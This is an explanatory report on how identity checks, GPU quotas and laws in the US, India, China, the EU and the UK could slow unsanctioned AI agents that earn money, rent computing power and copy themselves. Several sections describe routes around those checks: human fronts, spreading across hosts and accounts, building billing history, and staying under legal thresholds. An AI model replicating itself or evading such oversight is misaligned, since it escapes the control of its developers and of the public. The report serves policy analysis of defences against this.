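# Identity checks on computing power and payments as a brake on the growth of AI agents

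## Why would identity checks affect how fast AI agents multiply?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task in many steps, such as browsing websites, writing and running code, and using paid services. Most agents run on accounts that a person or company opened and pays for. Some researchers worry about unsanctioned agents, which run and acquire resources without the permission of their developer or any responsible operator. If such an agent could pay its own expenses, it could also start copies of itself, and the copies could do the same.

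Every copy of an AI agent needs computing power, which companies sell. Companies that rent out computers or handle payments often ask customers who they are. A know-your-customer (KYC) check is a seller's procedure for establishing who a customer is before or while serving them. US law requires banks to run these checks, but practice varies widely among sellers of computing power. An agent has no passport or face, so a check that relies on them might stop it, slow it down, or merely send it to another seller.

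### The growth loop

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent could sustain and multiply itself. The agent would earn money, buy computing power and install a copy of itself there, and the copy would then earn more money.

To multiply, an AI agent first needs money. The March 2026 essay *Personality Self-Replicators* lists possible sources, including gig work, prediction markets, donations and scams. To keep multiplying, the agent must earn enough to cover its costs. Qu and colleagues write this as E[R] ≥ C_op, where E[R] is expected revenue over some period and C_op is operating cost, which includes running the model, outside tools, server rental, transaction fees and the cost of failed attempts. When the agent tries to get paid, work platforms, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges may all ask who the recipient is. A self-hosted cryptocurrency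 wallet, which is controlled by whoever holds its keys, has no company behind it to check identity, but the agent must still find a seller who accepts the coins.

Next the agent needs an account with someone who rents out computers. The natural time to check identity is at sign-up, and the seller may check again when the customer orders more. These checks don't stop an intruder who breaks into servers instead of renting them, as in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

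Once the agent has an account, it rents machines and starts copies of itself on them. The seller usually has no new reason to check identity, since the copies run under an existing account. But Qu and colleagues call reliance on a single host or "identity-gated account" a choke point, because whoever closes it disables the agent, however much money the agent has. If the agent spreads over several hosts, the population survives as long as new copies start faster than existing ones are shut down. But spreading requires more accounts, and each one may bring another check. The copies then look for paid work, where platforms may check identity again, and the cycle repeats.

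Two reports give somewhat different pictures of how much identity checks would hinder an agent compared with the other steps in replication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on work by the evaluation organisation METR, found that models could already do many parts of replication. It named identity checks as one of the remaining gaps, along with setting up lasting deployments and getting past realistic security. In tests from the third quarter of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the five best models did well at obtaining computing power and money, but worse at copying themselves onto machines and keeping access to them. The tests used controlled, simplified settings, so a good score on obtaining computing power is weak evidence of how a model would do on a real seller's sign-up page.

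Both results are more than a year old, and models have improved a lot since. If anything, this is a reason to take identity checks more seriously. Setting up a server takes skill, which grows with each generation of models, but passing an effective identity check takes a real person who can be found afterwards, and better coding does not supply one. Whether the checks now in use actually require such a person is an empirical question.

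### Self-hosted and API-dependent agents

The accounts an agent needs depend on where its model runs.

An API-dependent agent is a program that sends requests to a model hosted by an AI company through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which one program uses another. The agent's instructions and memory, which make it distinct from other agents, are stored in a handful of text files. *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that these files total about 50 kilobytes for an agent built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, so copying them takes around a second. The agent also needs a small, ordinary server, which is cheap and sometimes free, and an account with an AI company or a firm that resells access to models. It does not need to rent GPUs, the specialised chips that run large models.

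A self-hosted agent keeps its model's weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, on hardware that it or a helper has rented or taken over. For the leading closed models, this would first require stealing the weights, which is difficult, partly because the files are so large. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that anyone can download open-weight models, run them on their own servers and train them further for a particular purpose. A self-hosted agent can therefore do without an AI company, but it needs an account with a seller of GPU time and a good deal more money.

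| | API-dependent agent | Self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it copies | Text files, about 50 kilobytes | Model weights, often a terabyte or more |
| Computer account | Small ordinary server | GPU server |
| Model account | With an AI company or reseller | None |
| Who can cut it off | The AI company, the host, the payment company | The host, the payment company |

An agent that relies on a model provider's API is far easier to copy than one that runs its own model, but one more company can stop it. The provider also sees the agent's requests, which a company renting out GPUs normally does not. This advantage for defenders is limited, because *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that an agent can switch providers and that open models will increasingly be good enough to replace the providers' models.

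### How many GPUs a copy needs

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how large a self-hosted agent can be. Its weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters. At about four bits each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, and the published files total 1.56 terabytes. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so the example is still current. People's Daily Online calls K3.1 Pro the largest open model in the world.

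To answer at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the memory of the GPUs running it. Data centres commonly install these chips eight to a server. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. It needs sixteen B200s, which have less memory. One server of eight H200s, an older chip, is also too small. It has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, and vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a configuration page, estimates that the model needs at least 1,680. For a smaller model, with one trillion parameters, vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* lists eight H200s. A fair rule of thumb is therefore one eight-GPU server per installed model, or two for the largest models on older chips.

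But one installed model can serve many agents at once, because their requests all use the same copy of the weights in memory. Each additional session needs only enough memory for its own conversation. In a deployment report on Moonshot AI's model page, a user ran K3 on sixteen H200s in two servers and measured 17 tokens (word fragments) per second for a single request. With 54 requests at once, the total reached 147 tokens per second and was still rising.

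That is a slow rate of less than three tokens per second for each session, and the test used short answers. The memory left for conversations held about 309,000 tokens, or under 6,000 for each of the 54 sessions. Agents on long tasks build up much longer histories, so fewer of them could be active at once on this hardware. Newer chips do better. vLLM measured 111 tokens per second for a single session on eight GB300s. Its test configuration allows up to 512 sessions, but that is a setting, not a measured load.

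Sellers check accounts, and the number of accounts need not grow with the number of agents. At 54 sessions for every sixteen GPUs, a thousand sessions would take about 300 GPUs, which could in principle be rented under one customer's name. Identity checks can also add delay. In the same deployment report, the model was ready about 13 minutes after launch, with the weights already in storage nearby. Moving 1.56 terabytes to a new site over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection adds some 20 minutes. If the technical work takes less than an hour, a check that holds up an account for two days is by far the slowest step in the loop.

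### What a check consists of

"Identity check" can mean identification, which is collecting a claimed name and details, or verification, which is testing that claim against documents, records or a live face. A web form that accepts any name the customer types identifies the customer without verifying anything.

Due diligence can continue after a customer opens an account. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes how banking practice could carry over to AI. The seller would ask what the customer intends to do, draw up a risk profile, watch for activity that does not match it, and report suspicious activity. One mismatch would be a customer using far more computing power than the stated project requires. Continued checks matter for a growing population of agents because an account that looked ordinary when it was opened may look suspicious a month later.

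Sellers' demands form a ladder with six rungs.

| Rung | What the customer supplies | What the seller then knows |
|---|---|---|
| None | Payment at most | That the money arrived |
| Email only | A working address | That someone, or some program, reads the mailbox |
| Payment card and phone | A card that clears and a number that receives a code | That a card issuer and a phone company have dealt with somebody |
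| Government ID with a live selfie | A document, and a matching face on camera | That a particular person took part in the sign-up |
| Company documents with named owners | Registration papers and the names of those in control | Which legal entity is buying, and who is behind it |
| A negotiated contract | Talks with staff, and signatures | What the customer says the capacity is for, and whom to hold to the terms |

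The weaker checks mostly test whether the customer controls something, such as a phone number or a mailbox, and software can control a mailbox. When a seller asks for a payment card, it relies on a check that the card issuer made, or should have made. The seller itself tries to tie the account to a human being only when it asks for government ID or uses a stronger check.

Even the stricter identity checks treat the customer as a person or a company. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security problems when agents buy and sell, asks whether the customer behind an agent-controlled payment account is the person who deployed the agent, the company that provides the model, or the developer of the framework. One proposed answer is called "Know Your Agent". In the version in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a firm would establish who operates an agent, which legal person stands behind it, what it may spend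 and who can switch it off. The firm would also keep monitoring the agent, since it can change its tools or underlying model after sign-up. This would help honest operators declare their agents. An unsanctioned agent, however, could not truthfully name a legal person who stands behind it, and would have good reason to pose as an ordinary human customer.

### People who lend an identity

An agent may also have a person open the account for it. The person presents a real document and a real face, so the check correctly verifies them, but the agent still gets its server.

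Some people would knowingly help the agents. *Personality Self-Replicators* says people may help at any stage, because an agent persuades or pays them, or out of ideology, and it cites a developer who wants to create self-replicating agents and release them. Developers could also help for profit. Qu and colleagues describe copies that share a wallet with the developer or pass on part of their surplus, and they expect such arrangements to appear before fully independent agents. The first agents to spread might therefore have a willing person with valid identity documents from the start. Other helpers would be deceived. Someone who takes a remote job and opens accounts for what looks like a normal business might never learn that no human runs it.

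Even in these cases, a check gives investigators the name of a person they can question, which a wallet alone does not. It also makes the agent's growth depend on how many people it can recruit and keep.

### Delay, throttle and ceiling

A check can act on a growing population in three ways, and the difference matters more than how strict the check looks on paper.

- **Delay** postpones the start of growth. An agent spends three weeks finding someone whose ID will open an account, and then grows as fast as it would have without the check.
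- **Throttle** slows the rate of growth. Each account covers only one server, so every further server has to wait for another person to sign up.
- **Ceiling** caps the size that the population can reach. If the only sellers willing to serve the agent own 2,000 GPUs between them, growth stops at whatever 2,000 GPUs can run.

The same identity check can delay the growth of AI agents, slow it, or cap it, depending on the seller's other rules and the rest of the market. A seller who asks for a government ID once and then fills orders of any size only delays growth. If the seller also limits how much a new customer can rent, the ID check slows growth, because the agent needs more identities to expand. A cap is harder to build because it depends on the whole market, since one large seller that doesn't check identity can raise the cap for every agent able to pay.

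## What does the law require of companies that rent out computing power?

A law can bind every seller in a country, so it can cap the growth of an agent population where one careful company cannot. India and China require far more of sellers than the United States, which has no general law requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. The United States came closest in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers, but the proposal appears to have gone no further. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 requires some data centres to look into their customers, but only where companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries might be renting hundreds of AI chips.

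### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers, the companies that rent out servers, storage and networks, to verify the identity of foreign customers. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the rule proposed by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that the order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers to steal data or spy, then moved quickly to replacements. Some could rent through foreign resellers, who might keep no record of their buyers. Investigators would have much the same trouble with an unsanctioned AI agent that loses one host and looks for another.

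An executive order instructs government departments, so cloud companies have no duties under this one until Commerce issues a final rule. Commerce asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21 comments. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI that added duties concerning resellers and the training of large models. Commerce published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024.

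The Department of Commerce's draft regulation (2024) would have applied to any US person offering an IaaS product, including companies that only resell one. Covered products included virtual private servers (slices of a physical machine), whole machines and free trials, with no minimum order. The rule would therefore have covered the small, ordinary server that an API-dependent agent needs as well as a GPU cluster.

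Each provider would have kept a written customer identification program, adapted to its size and risks, and used it first to separate US customers from foreign ones. A US person meant a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, an entity organised under US law, or anyone located in the United States. The provider would have had to consider both the customer and every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercised substantial control over the customer or held at least 25 percent of it. If all of them were US persons, the remaining duties would not have applied.

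Whether a provider classed a customer as American or foreign would have mattered a great deal for an unsanctioned agent. The draft required providers to use "reasonable due diligence" to find out who a customer really was, rather than take the customer's word for being American. But it let them choose the method, and a provider that did this casually would have applied strict checks only to people who admitted to being foreign. An American who knowingly opened an account for an agent would have fallen outside the program.

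From a foreign customer, the provider had to collect:

- a full legal name, or every name under which a business operates;
- an address, and the places from which the customer would use the service;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet address;
- an email address and a telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, with dates and times.

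A company also had to state where it was organised and who its beneficial owners were. The provider had to verify these identities before opening the account, using documents, other methods, or both. It needed a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity. Commerce did not require a passport or a live selfie, so a cautious provider and a lax one might rely on quite different evidence. A provider that could not form this belief needed a procedure for refusing the account, closing it, or allowing restricted use under closer monitoring in the meantime. Providers had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used.

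The draft also required American providers to make sure that their foreign resellers ran identification programs. It allowed Commerce to restrict or forbid accounts for a particular foreign person, or for people in a jurisdiction that hosted a lot of malicious activity. Providers could apply for an exemption if their own program for deterring abuse was good enough.

A large-model reporting duty would also have required providers to tell Commerce when a foreign person did business with them to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would have named the customer and disclosed the training run. Commerce was to set the technical criteria, starting from models with at least tens of billions of parameters. This duty would have done little about self-replicating agents, even in large numbers, because it concerned training. Somebody could have rented a thousand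 GPUs to run copies of an open-weight model without triggering a report.

The comments that Commerce received in 2021 are evidence of what companies did without a legal duty. Commenters told the Bureau of Industry and Security that providers did not all collect the same data before opening an account, but normally required an email address and a payment method, which are the second and third rungs of the ladder of checks. Because of their date, the comments describe the starting point rather than current practice. Some commenters also expected identity checks to fail because skilled attackers would get past them.

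### What remains of it

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. This ended the presidential instructions to require reports on large training runs and to make foreign resellers verify their customers. He did not revoke Executive Order 13984, which he had signed himself. The core of the 2024 proposal, the identification program for foreign customers, rests on that order, so Commerce could still finish that part without a new presidential order.

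The Department of Commerce seems not to have finalized its draft regulations. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the draft as proposed and not enacted in March 2025, and there is no sign of a final version since. The order doesn't clearly require one either. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the order as requiring the Secretary to propose regulations for comment, which the Secretary did in January 2024.

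American cloud companies have one legal duty that applies to every customer, however small the sale. Sanctions law forbids them to do business with people and organisations on the Treasury's sanctions lists, and a seller can be liable even if it did not know the customer was listed. Companies therefore commonly check customers' names against the lists, but this would not catch an agent that signed up under an ordinary invented name.

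### The export rule of November 2026

The US government has also addressed the customers of data centres through its controls on exporting AI chips. For years, these controls covered only the physical chips. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this position to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls. The Bureau confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore lawfully rent one in a third country.

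The Bureau narrowed that gap with an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect at once while the agency collects comments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round chip controls by renting from data centres in third countries. The rule has been in force since 19 November 2026, and its main provision for data centres is section 744.24 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

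According to the text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips when three conditions hold together:

1. The chips are going to a data centre that will provide access to "a significant volume of computing power", directly or indirectly.
2. The access is for an entity that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country in Group D:5.
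3. The company making the transfer has "knowledge" of this.

Group D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than twenty, including China, Iran and North Korea. A customer is classified by the country its company belongs to, not by where its users are, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company counts as Chinese.

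The duty to obtain a licence falls first on whoever ships the chips, but it can later fall on the data centre operator. If a data centre in Norway buys 2,000 chips for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a subsidiary of a Chinese company, the operator needs a licence because the use has changed, even though it had no part in the original export. Operators that were already serving such customers above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

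How much an operator must find out about its customers depends largely on how the law defines "knowledge". US export regulations define it to include awareness of a high probability, and they allow officials to infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts, so an operator cannot protect itself by asking no questions. The Bureau also writes that data centres must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including checking whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. In practice, this means asking corporate customers for their registration, headquarters and chain of owners, and then watching for changes.

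Those questions are about companies, and whether a company is Chinese does not depend on which person opened the account, or whether a person opened it at all. A due-diligence file could correctly identify a customer as a Portuguese company with Portuguese owners and contain nothing about the software that places its orders.

The rule also has a geographical limit. Its operative paragraph covers data centres "wherever located", but the licence requirement applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not apply when an American maker sells a chip to a data centre in Texas. The Bureau's own summary refers to overseas data centres, and nearly all of the rule's effect will probably be there.

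### What the threshold means in chips

A "significant volume" of computing power is anything above 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip.

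Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers. The H200 has more memory but the same processing speed, so the threshold is the same number of H200s. The newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations per second, or 36,000 TPP, so about 330 of them reach the threshold. Because the threshold is set in processing power, reaching it will take fewer chips as they improve.

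An agent population can grow fairly large below this threshold. One user ran 54 sessions of the Kimi K3 model at once on two servers with a total of sixteen H200s. That hardware comes to about 253,000 TPP, around 2 percent of the threshold. At the same ratio, 760 chips would support about 2,500 sessions. Those sessions would be slow, but newer chips would allow many more.

A customer who rents sixteen GPUs is therefore far too small for the rule to apply. The rule also covers only customers with a link to an arms-embargoed country, so anyone else can rent ten thousand GPUs without triggering a licence requirement. Most plausible fronts for an unsanctioned agent would meet neither condition.

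The counting method makes this slightly less clear. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the total covers a single data centre or several "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one whole. The firm says the threshold applies to computing power for "companies" from the listed countries, in the plural, while the Bureau's background text refers to "an entity". If operators must add up all their Chinese customers, even a small one could push an operator over the threshold, so operators would have reason to ask small customers where they are from. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the counting method key issues for the comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027. On either reading, each operator counts only its own linked sites, so the rule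 does not add together what one customer rents from unrelated companies.

The rule may still affect customers it does not cover, because an operator must ask all its large customers to find out which have Chinese parent companies. Anyone who wants several hundred GPUs from a data centre outside the United States should now expect questions about ownership. These questions would slow the growth of an agent population only when a single order was big enough to attract attention, so they would not affect the first thousand copies.

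### Licences for chips sent to China

One American regulation explicitly requires know-your-customer checks, and it applies to data centres in China. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse licences to ship chips such as the H200 there. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review if the exporter meets a list of conditions, several of which concern the people who will use the chips remotely.

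The recipient must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep out unauthorised remote users, chiefly military and intelligence bodies and companies on US blacklists. The exporter must obtain a description of those procedures and submit it to the Bureau. It must also supply a list of intended remote users who are located, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. If the recipient rents the chips out, the exporter must verify that neither the recipient nor its cloud customers will give remote access to forbidden parties.

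These conditions set no minimum amount of computing power, so in principle the list includes a customer who rents a single chip. That makes them stricter on paper than section 744.24. But they cover only chips that reach China or Macau under these licences, and the Bureau learns about the checks from the recipient's own description. The procedures also target a particular kind of customer, so a recipient could satisfy them by screening out the Chinese military and still rent to an unknown small company.

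The Bureau was less strict with operators earlier in 2026. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for chips destined for companies from the embargoed countries, but added that bona fide data centre operators did not have to stop using the chips they had. Six months later, it expected operators to look into who owned their customers. Morrison Foerster note that the November rule also contains "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, which gives operators another reason to find out who their customers have been.

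### What Congress is considering

The November rule applies only if a chip has been exported, because export law gives the Bureau no clear power over remote access itself. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let Commerce regulate a foreign person's remote access to controlled technology in the same way as a shipment. A rule under the act could cover data centres in the United States. The House of Representatives passed a version in September 2024, which expired when that Congress ended, and passed the bill again in January 2026.

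The Senate had apparently not followed by mid-November, when *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) mentioned a bill still pending there. Johnson reports that Commerce based the November rule on the 2018 act as it stands. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. In early December, members were also considering adding stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but they had not agreed on them.

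Neither route would amount to a general identity check. The Remote Access Security Act authorizes Commerce to write a rule, but cloud companies would have no new duty until it did. Like the existing rules, the new one would very likely focus on whether a customer is linked to a country of concern. It would help against unsanctioned agents mainly as a by-product, if providers found it simplest to identify every customer.

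### India and China record every customer

India adopted a broader duty in 2022. On 28 April of that year CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, issued directions to data centres and to providers of cloud services, virtual private servers and virtual private networks (VPNs, which hide a user's internet address). These companies must record:

- validated names, addresses and contact numbers of customers;
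- the dates for which customers hire the service, and their purpose in hiring it;
- the internet addresses assigned to customers, and the email and internet addresses used at sign-up;
- the "ownership pattern" of the customers.

They must keep the records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

The directions resemble the 2024 American proposal, with two large differences. They apply to domestic customers as well as foreign ones, so providers can't make mistakes in telling the two apart. They also require a stated purpose, which a provider can compare with how the customer later uses the service. The requirement that names be "validated" is less helpful, because CERT-In did not prescribe how a company should validate them.

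Several large VPN companies responded by removing their servers from India, but kept selling to Indian customers from machines abroad. A national rule like this governs only the sellers who stay, so India's directions lower the limit on the growth of AI agents by roughly the capacity of the Indian market and have no effect elsewhere.

China's rules go further because they rest on a national system of real-name registration. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires network operators to obtain users' real identities before providing network access, domain registration or a phone line, and to refuse service to anyone who does not identify themselves. The Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since December 2022, explicitly extends this duty to server hosting and cloud services, and neither law exempts small customers.

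Chinese phone companies must identify a buyer before issuing a number, and since December 2019 they have had to scan the buyer's face. A cloud company in China that sends a code to a mobile phone therefore relies on a stronger check than a company elsewhere that sends the same code to a number bought with cash. Someone could still open an account for an AI agent, either willingly or because they were deceived, but each new account would need a registered person behind it.

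### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU and the UK regulate cloud companies closely, but neither generally requires them to identify their customers. The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires cloud providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents. Its rule on collecting and verifying customer data covers only people who register domain names. The Digital Services Act requires many online marketplaces to identify the traders who sell to consumers through them. On a GPU marketplace, the trader would be the hardware's owner, so the law could require the marketplace to identify the owner but not the person or program renting the hardware.

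European data protection law somewhat discourages identity checks. A company must have a legal basis for holding personal data and may not hold more than it needs, so a hosting firm that wanted a copy of every customer's passport would have to justify it. The law does not forbid such checks, and fraud prevention can be a sufficient reason for them, but a statute requiring them would settle whether they are justified. Since August 2026, the EU's e-evidence regulation has let prosecutors in one member state order a provider in another to hand over subscriber data. They receive only what the provider has, which may be an email address and the last digits of a card.

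Britain's security regulations for cloud services likewise cover resilience and incidents, and exclude small providers. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can order a telecommunications operator to retain certain records, but such an order does not require the operator to verify names. Identity checks on company directors, which fall outside cloud law, may matter more. Since November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity with the companies register, with existing directors following over the next year. A hosting firm can now expect a verified person behind a British company if it asks for the company's registration papers.

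The EU and the UK also enforce sanctions lists, which affect small customers in much the same way as US lists do. The table shows how the rules differ for a customer who wants one server.

| Jurisdiction and rule | Who is covered | What is checked | Smallest customer caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, sanctions law | All US sellers | Whether the customer is on a sanctions list | Any listed customer |
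| US, 2024 proposal (not in force) | US infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers | Identity, address, payment source and owners of foreign customers | Any foreign customer, including on a free trial |
| US, January 2026 licence conditions | Recipients in China or Macau of chips licensed under the policy | Remote users, mainly for military links or a place on a blacklist | Any remote user linked to the eight listed places |
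| US, November 2026 rule | Chip exporters and data centre operators, mainly abroad | Headquarters, ultimate parent and ownership | Embargoed-country companies above 12,000,000 TPP, about 760 H100s, possibly counted together |
| India, 2022 directions | Data centres, cloud, virtual server and VPN providers | Validated name and contact details, purpose, ownership | Any customer |
| China, real-name laws | Network operators, hosting and cloud companies | Real identity | Any customer |
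| EU | No general duty for cloud companies | Sanctions lists | Any listed customer |
| UK | No general duty for cloud companies | Sanctions lists | Any listed customer |

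## What must a new customer show to rent GPUs from a cloud company or marketplace?

Outside India and China, most sellers of computing power may legally decide what to require of a new customer. Most want an email address and a payment method, many want a phone number, and few ask everyone for an identity document. Sellers also usually set a quota on how much one account may run at once, even if the customer can pay for more. At the largest clouds, a new account's GPU quota is often zero.

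### The largest clouds

The three largest clouds are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A new AWS customer gives an email address, contact details and a payment method, then enters a code that AWS sends to a phone. AWS calls this step "Identity verification", though it shows only that the customer can receive messages at that number. AWS also places a small hold on the card and requires the billing address to match the bank's records. Activation typically takes minutes but can take up to 24 hours.

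AWS asks for much more in India, to comply with the 2022 directions. The name on the account must exactly match the name on an official document, according to AWS's *Manage accounts in India*. AWS therefore already has a working document check, and it probably leaves the check out of its ordinary sign-up because it would add costs and drive away customers.

AWS is also trying out a simpler sign-up with a limited number of customers. It uses an existing login from Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon. AWS's *Compare sign-up options* says this sign-up doesn't give access to every AWS service.

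Azure also relies on a phone code and a card. It does not accept virtual or prepaid cards, according to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot issues when you sign up for a new account*. This makes the card a somewhat better check, because a prepaid card may have no known holder. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot a declined card* explains that businesses can arrange to pay by invoice instead.

Google Cloud verifies identity documents for at least some customers. In *A Student's Detailed 2-Day Journey*, a post on Google's developer forum, a student reports that the quota prevented them from renting a GPU even though their account was paid and "ID-verified".

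### How GPU quotas work

*Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists the starting quotas for AWS's separate European cloud. A new account may run ordinary machines with five virtual processors (vCPUs) in total, enough for a small server or two. The quota for the main families of GPU machines is zero. AWS's other regions seem to work the same way. A reply in the forum thread *Cloudformation for AMI with GPU fails with vCPU limit of 0?* explains that the quota for P instances, which have AWS's most powerful GPUs, starts at zero and grows as the customer uses the account.

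AWS measures GPU quotas in vCPUs too, because each type of GPU machine comes with a fixed number of them. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* lists a server with eight B200 chips at 192 vCPUs. Running one copy of the Kimi K3 model takes sixteen B200s, so a customer would need the quota raised from 0 to 384. A smaller increase might not help, because a quota of 64 would cover four single-H100 machines at 16 vCPUs each but not one eight-GPU server.

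Each AWS quota covers one account in one region, so a customer who needs GPUs in two regions has to ask twice. Google Cloud sets regional quotas for each GPU model and also gives new accounts a global quota that caps their total across all regions, according to its *Allocation quotas*. The same document lists no standard quota for servers with H200s, B200s or newer chips. Customers can get those only through a committed contract or as preemptible machines, which Google can take back when it needs them. A population of agents on preemptible machines would have to survive losing them without notice.

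Microsoft's quotas follow a similar pattern. Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas for hub resources (classic)*, which covers part of its Foundry AI platform, lists a default of 24 to 300 processor cores per region, but specialised GPU families may start at zero. For a related service, Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas and limits for resources with Azure Machine Learning* states that "GPUs also default to zero cores."

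These limits have little effect on an API-dependent agent, since its small server fits within the quota for ordinary machines. But a self-hosted agent can't start its first copy until a person or an automated system approves a higher quota.

### How customers get a higher quota

A customer can wait for a quota increase or request one. AWS raises quotas automatically as customers use their accounts, and users report that it also grants small requests automatically while its staff review large ones. The request form has a field for the intended use. Google Cloud's *How to request more project quota* lists some of the factors Google considers, including what most legitimate customers use, the customer's own history and any past penalties for abuse.

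A quota request takes days to review. SkyPilot's *Requesting Quota Increase*, part of the manual for a program that runs AI work on many clouds, says the large clouds usually take "a few days". Valohai's *Requesting more Azure virtual machine quota* reports a day or two for Microsoft. Both estimates come from companies that help customers through the process, not from the cloud companies themselves. Once Google approves a request, the new quota appears in about 15 minutes, according to Google Cloud's *GPU quota*, so nearly all of the wait is for the decision.

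Some customers never get approval. The student with the verified account was still blocked after three days. In *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, miend describes automatic refusals despite a long billing history. Google's sales staff then told miend they could do nothing for a personal project that did not belong to an organisation. In *Quota*, Bavireddy says eligibility depends on usage history and refers the customer to the sales team, which answers in two to three business days. These cases show that Google sometimes turns away real people with real documents, but not how often, because people who get their quota quickly seldom post about it.

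Startups also complain about the process. Jamison (2026), in *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant*, calls it "complex and error-prone" and offers a prompt for having a language model prepare the requests, a part of the process that an AI agent could easily do itself.

Quotas depend mainly on an account's history, and cloud companies set them for commercial reasons. Google describes them as protection against sudden spikes in demand, and Microsoft compares a quota to a credit limit. An agent with no legal identity but three months of paid bills might get a larger quota than an honest student with a week-old account. Quotas therefore mostly slow the growth of an agent population, because each new account must spend time and money on small machines before it can rent large ones.

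GPU shortages also cause some of the delay. A reply in the Microsoft forum thread *Why are my all my GPU quota increases failing* advises customers to request GPU quota one to three months before they need it because of supply problems. This delay slows an unsanctioned agent as much as any other customer, but it will end when supply catches up.

### Specialist GPU clouds

Specialist GPU clouds, which mainly rent out AI chips, range from those that vet every customer to those that let a stranger start renting within minutes.

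CoreWeave, one of the strictest providers, must approve an organisation before its sales team sends an invitation to open an account. CoreWeave's older *Quickstart Guide*, from 2024, told applicants that staff reviewed every application by hand, which could take up to three business days. CoreWeave mostly sells large amounts of capacity to businesses, so its sales staff would want to talk to customers anyway.

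Nebius' *Self-service AI clusters* advertises up to 32 H100 and H200 GPUs at once, "without approval or talking to sales". Thirty-two H200s make up four eight-GPU servers, enough to run two copies of Kimi K3. At 54 sessions per copy, a single new account could run about 108 agent sessions, so a thousand sessions would take roughly ten such accounts. Nebius also grants a higher quota tier automatically, based on usage history, without telling the customer.

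Nebius's instant limit used to be lower, at 16 H100s and 8 H200s, and that was already an increase. The company explained that most users wanted more GPUs than they could get instantly, and that approvals added friction and took time. Competition pushes instant limits up in this way, and a company that kept a low limit for safety would lose honest customers to its rivals.

Lambda does not check identity documents but limits how customers can pay. According to the 2025 version of Lambda's *Billing*, the company accepted only major credit cards, refused debit and prepaid cards, and placed a $10 hold on the card to test it. It served a fixed list of countries and treated purchases made through a VPN as suspicious. These rules exclude many honest customers who have no credit card or live in a country Lambda doesn't serve.

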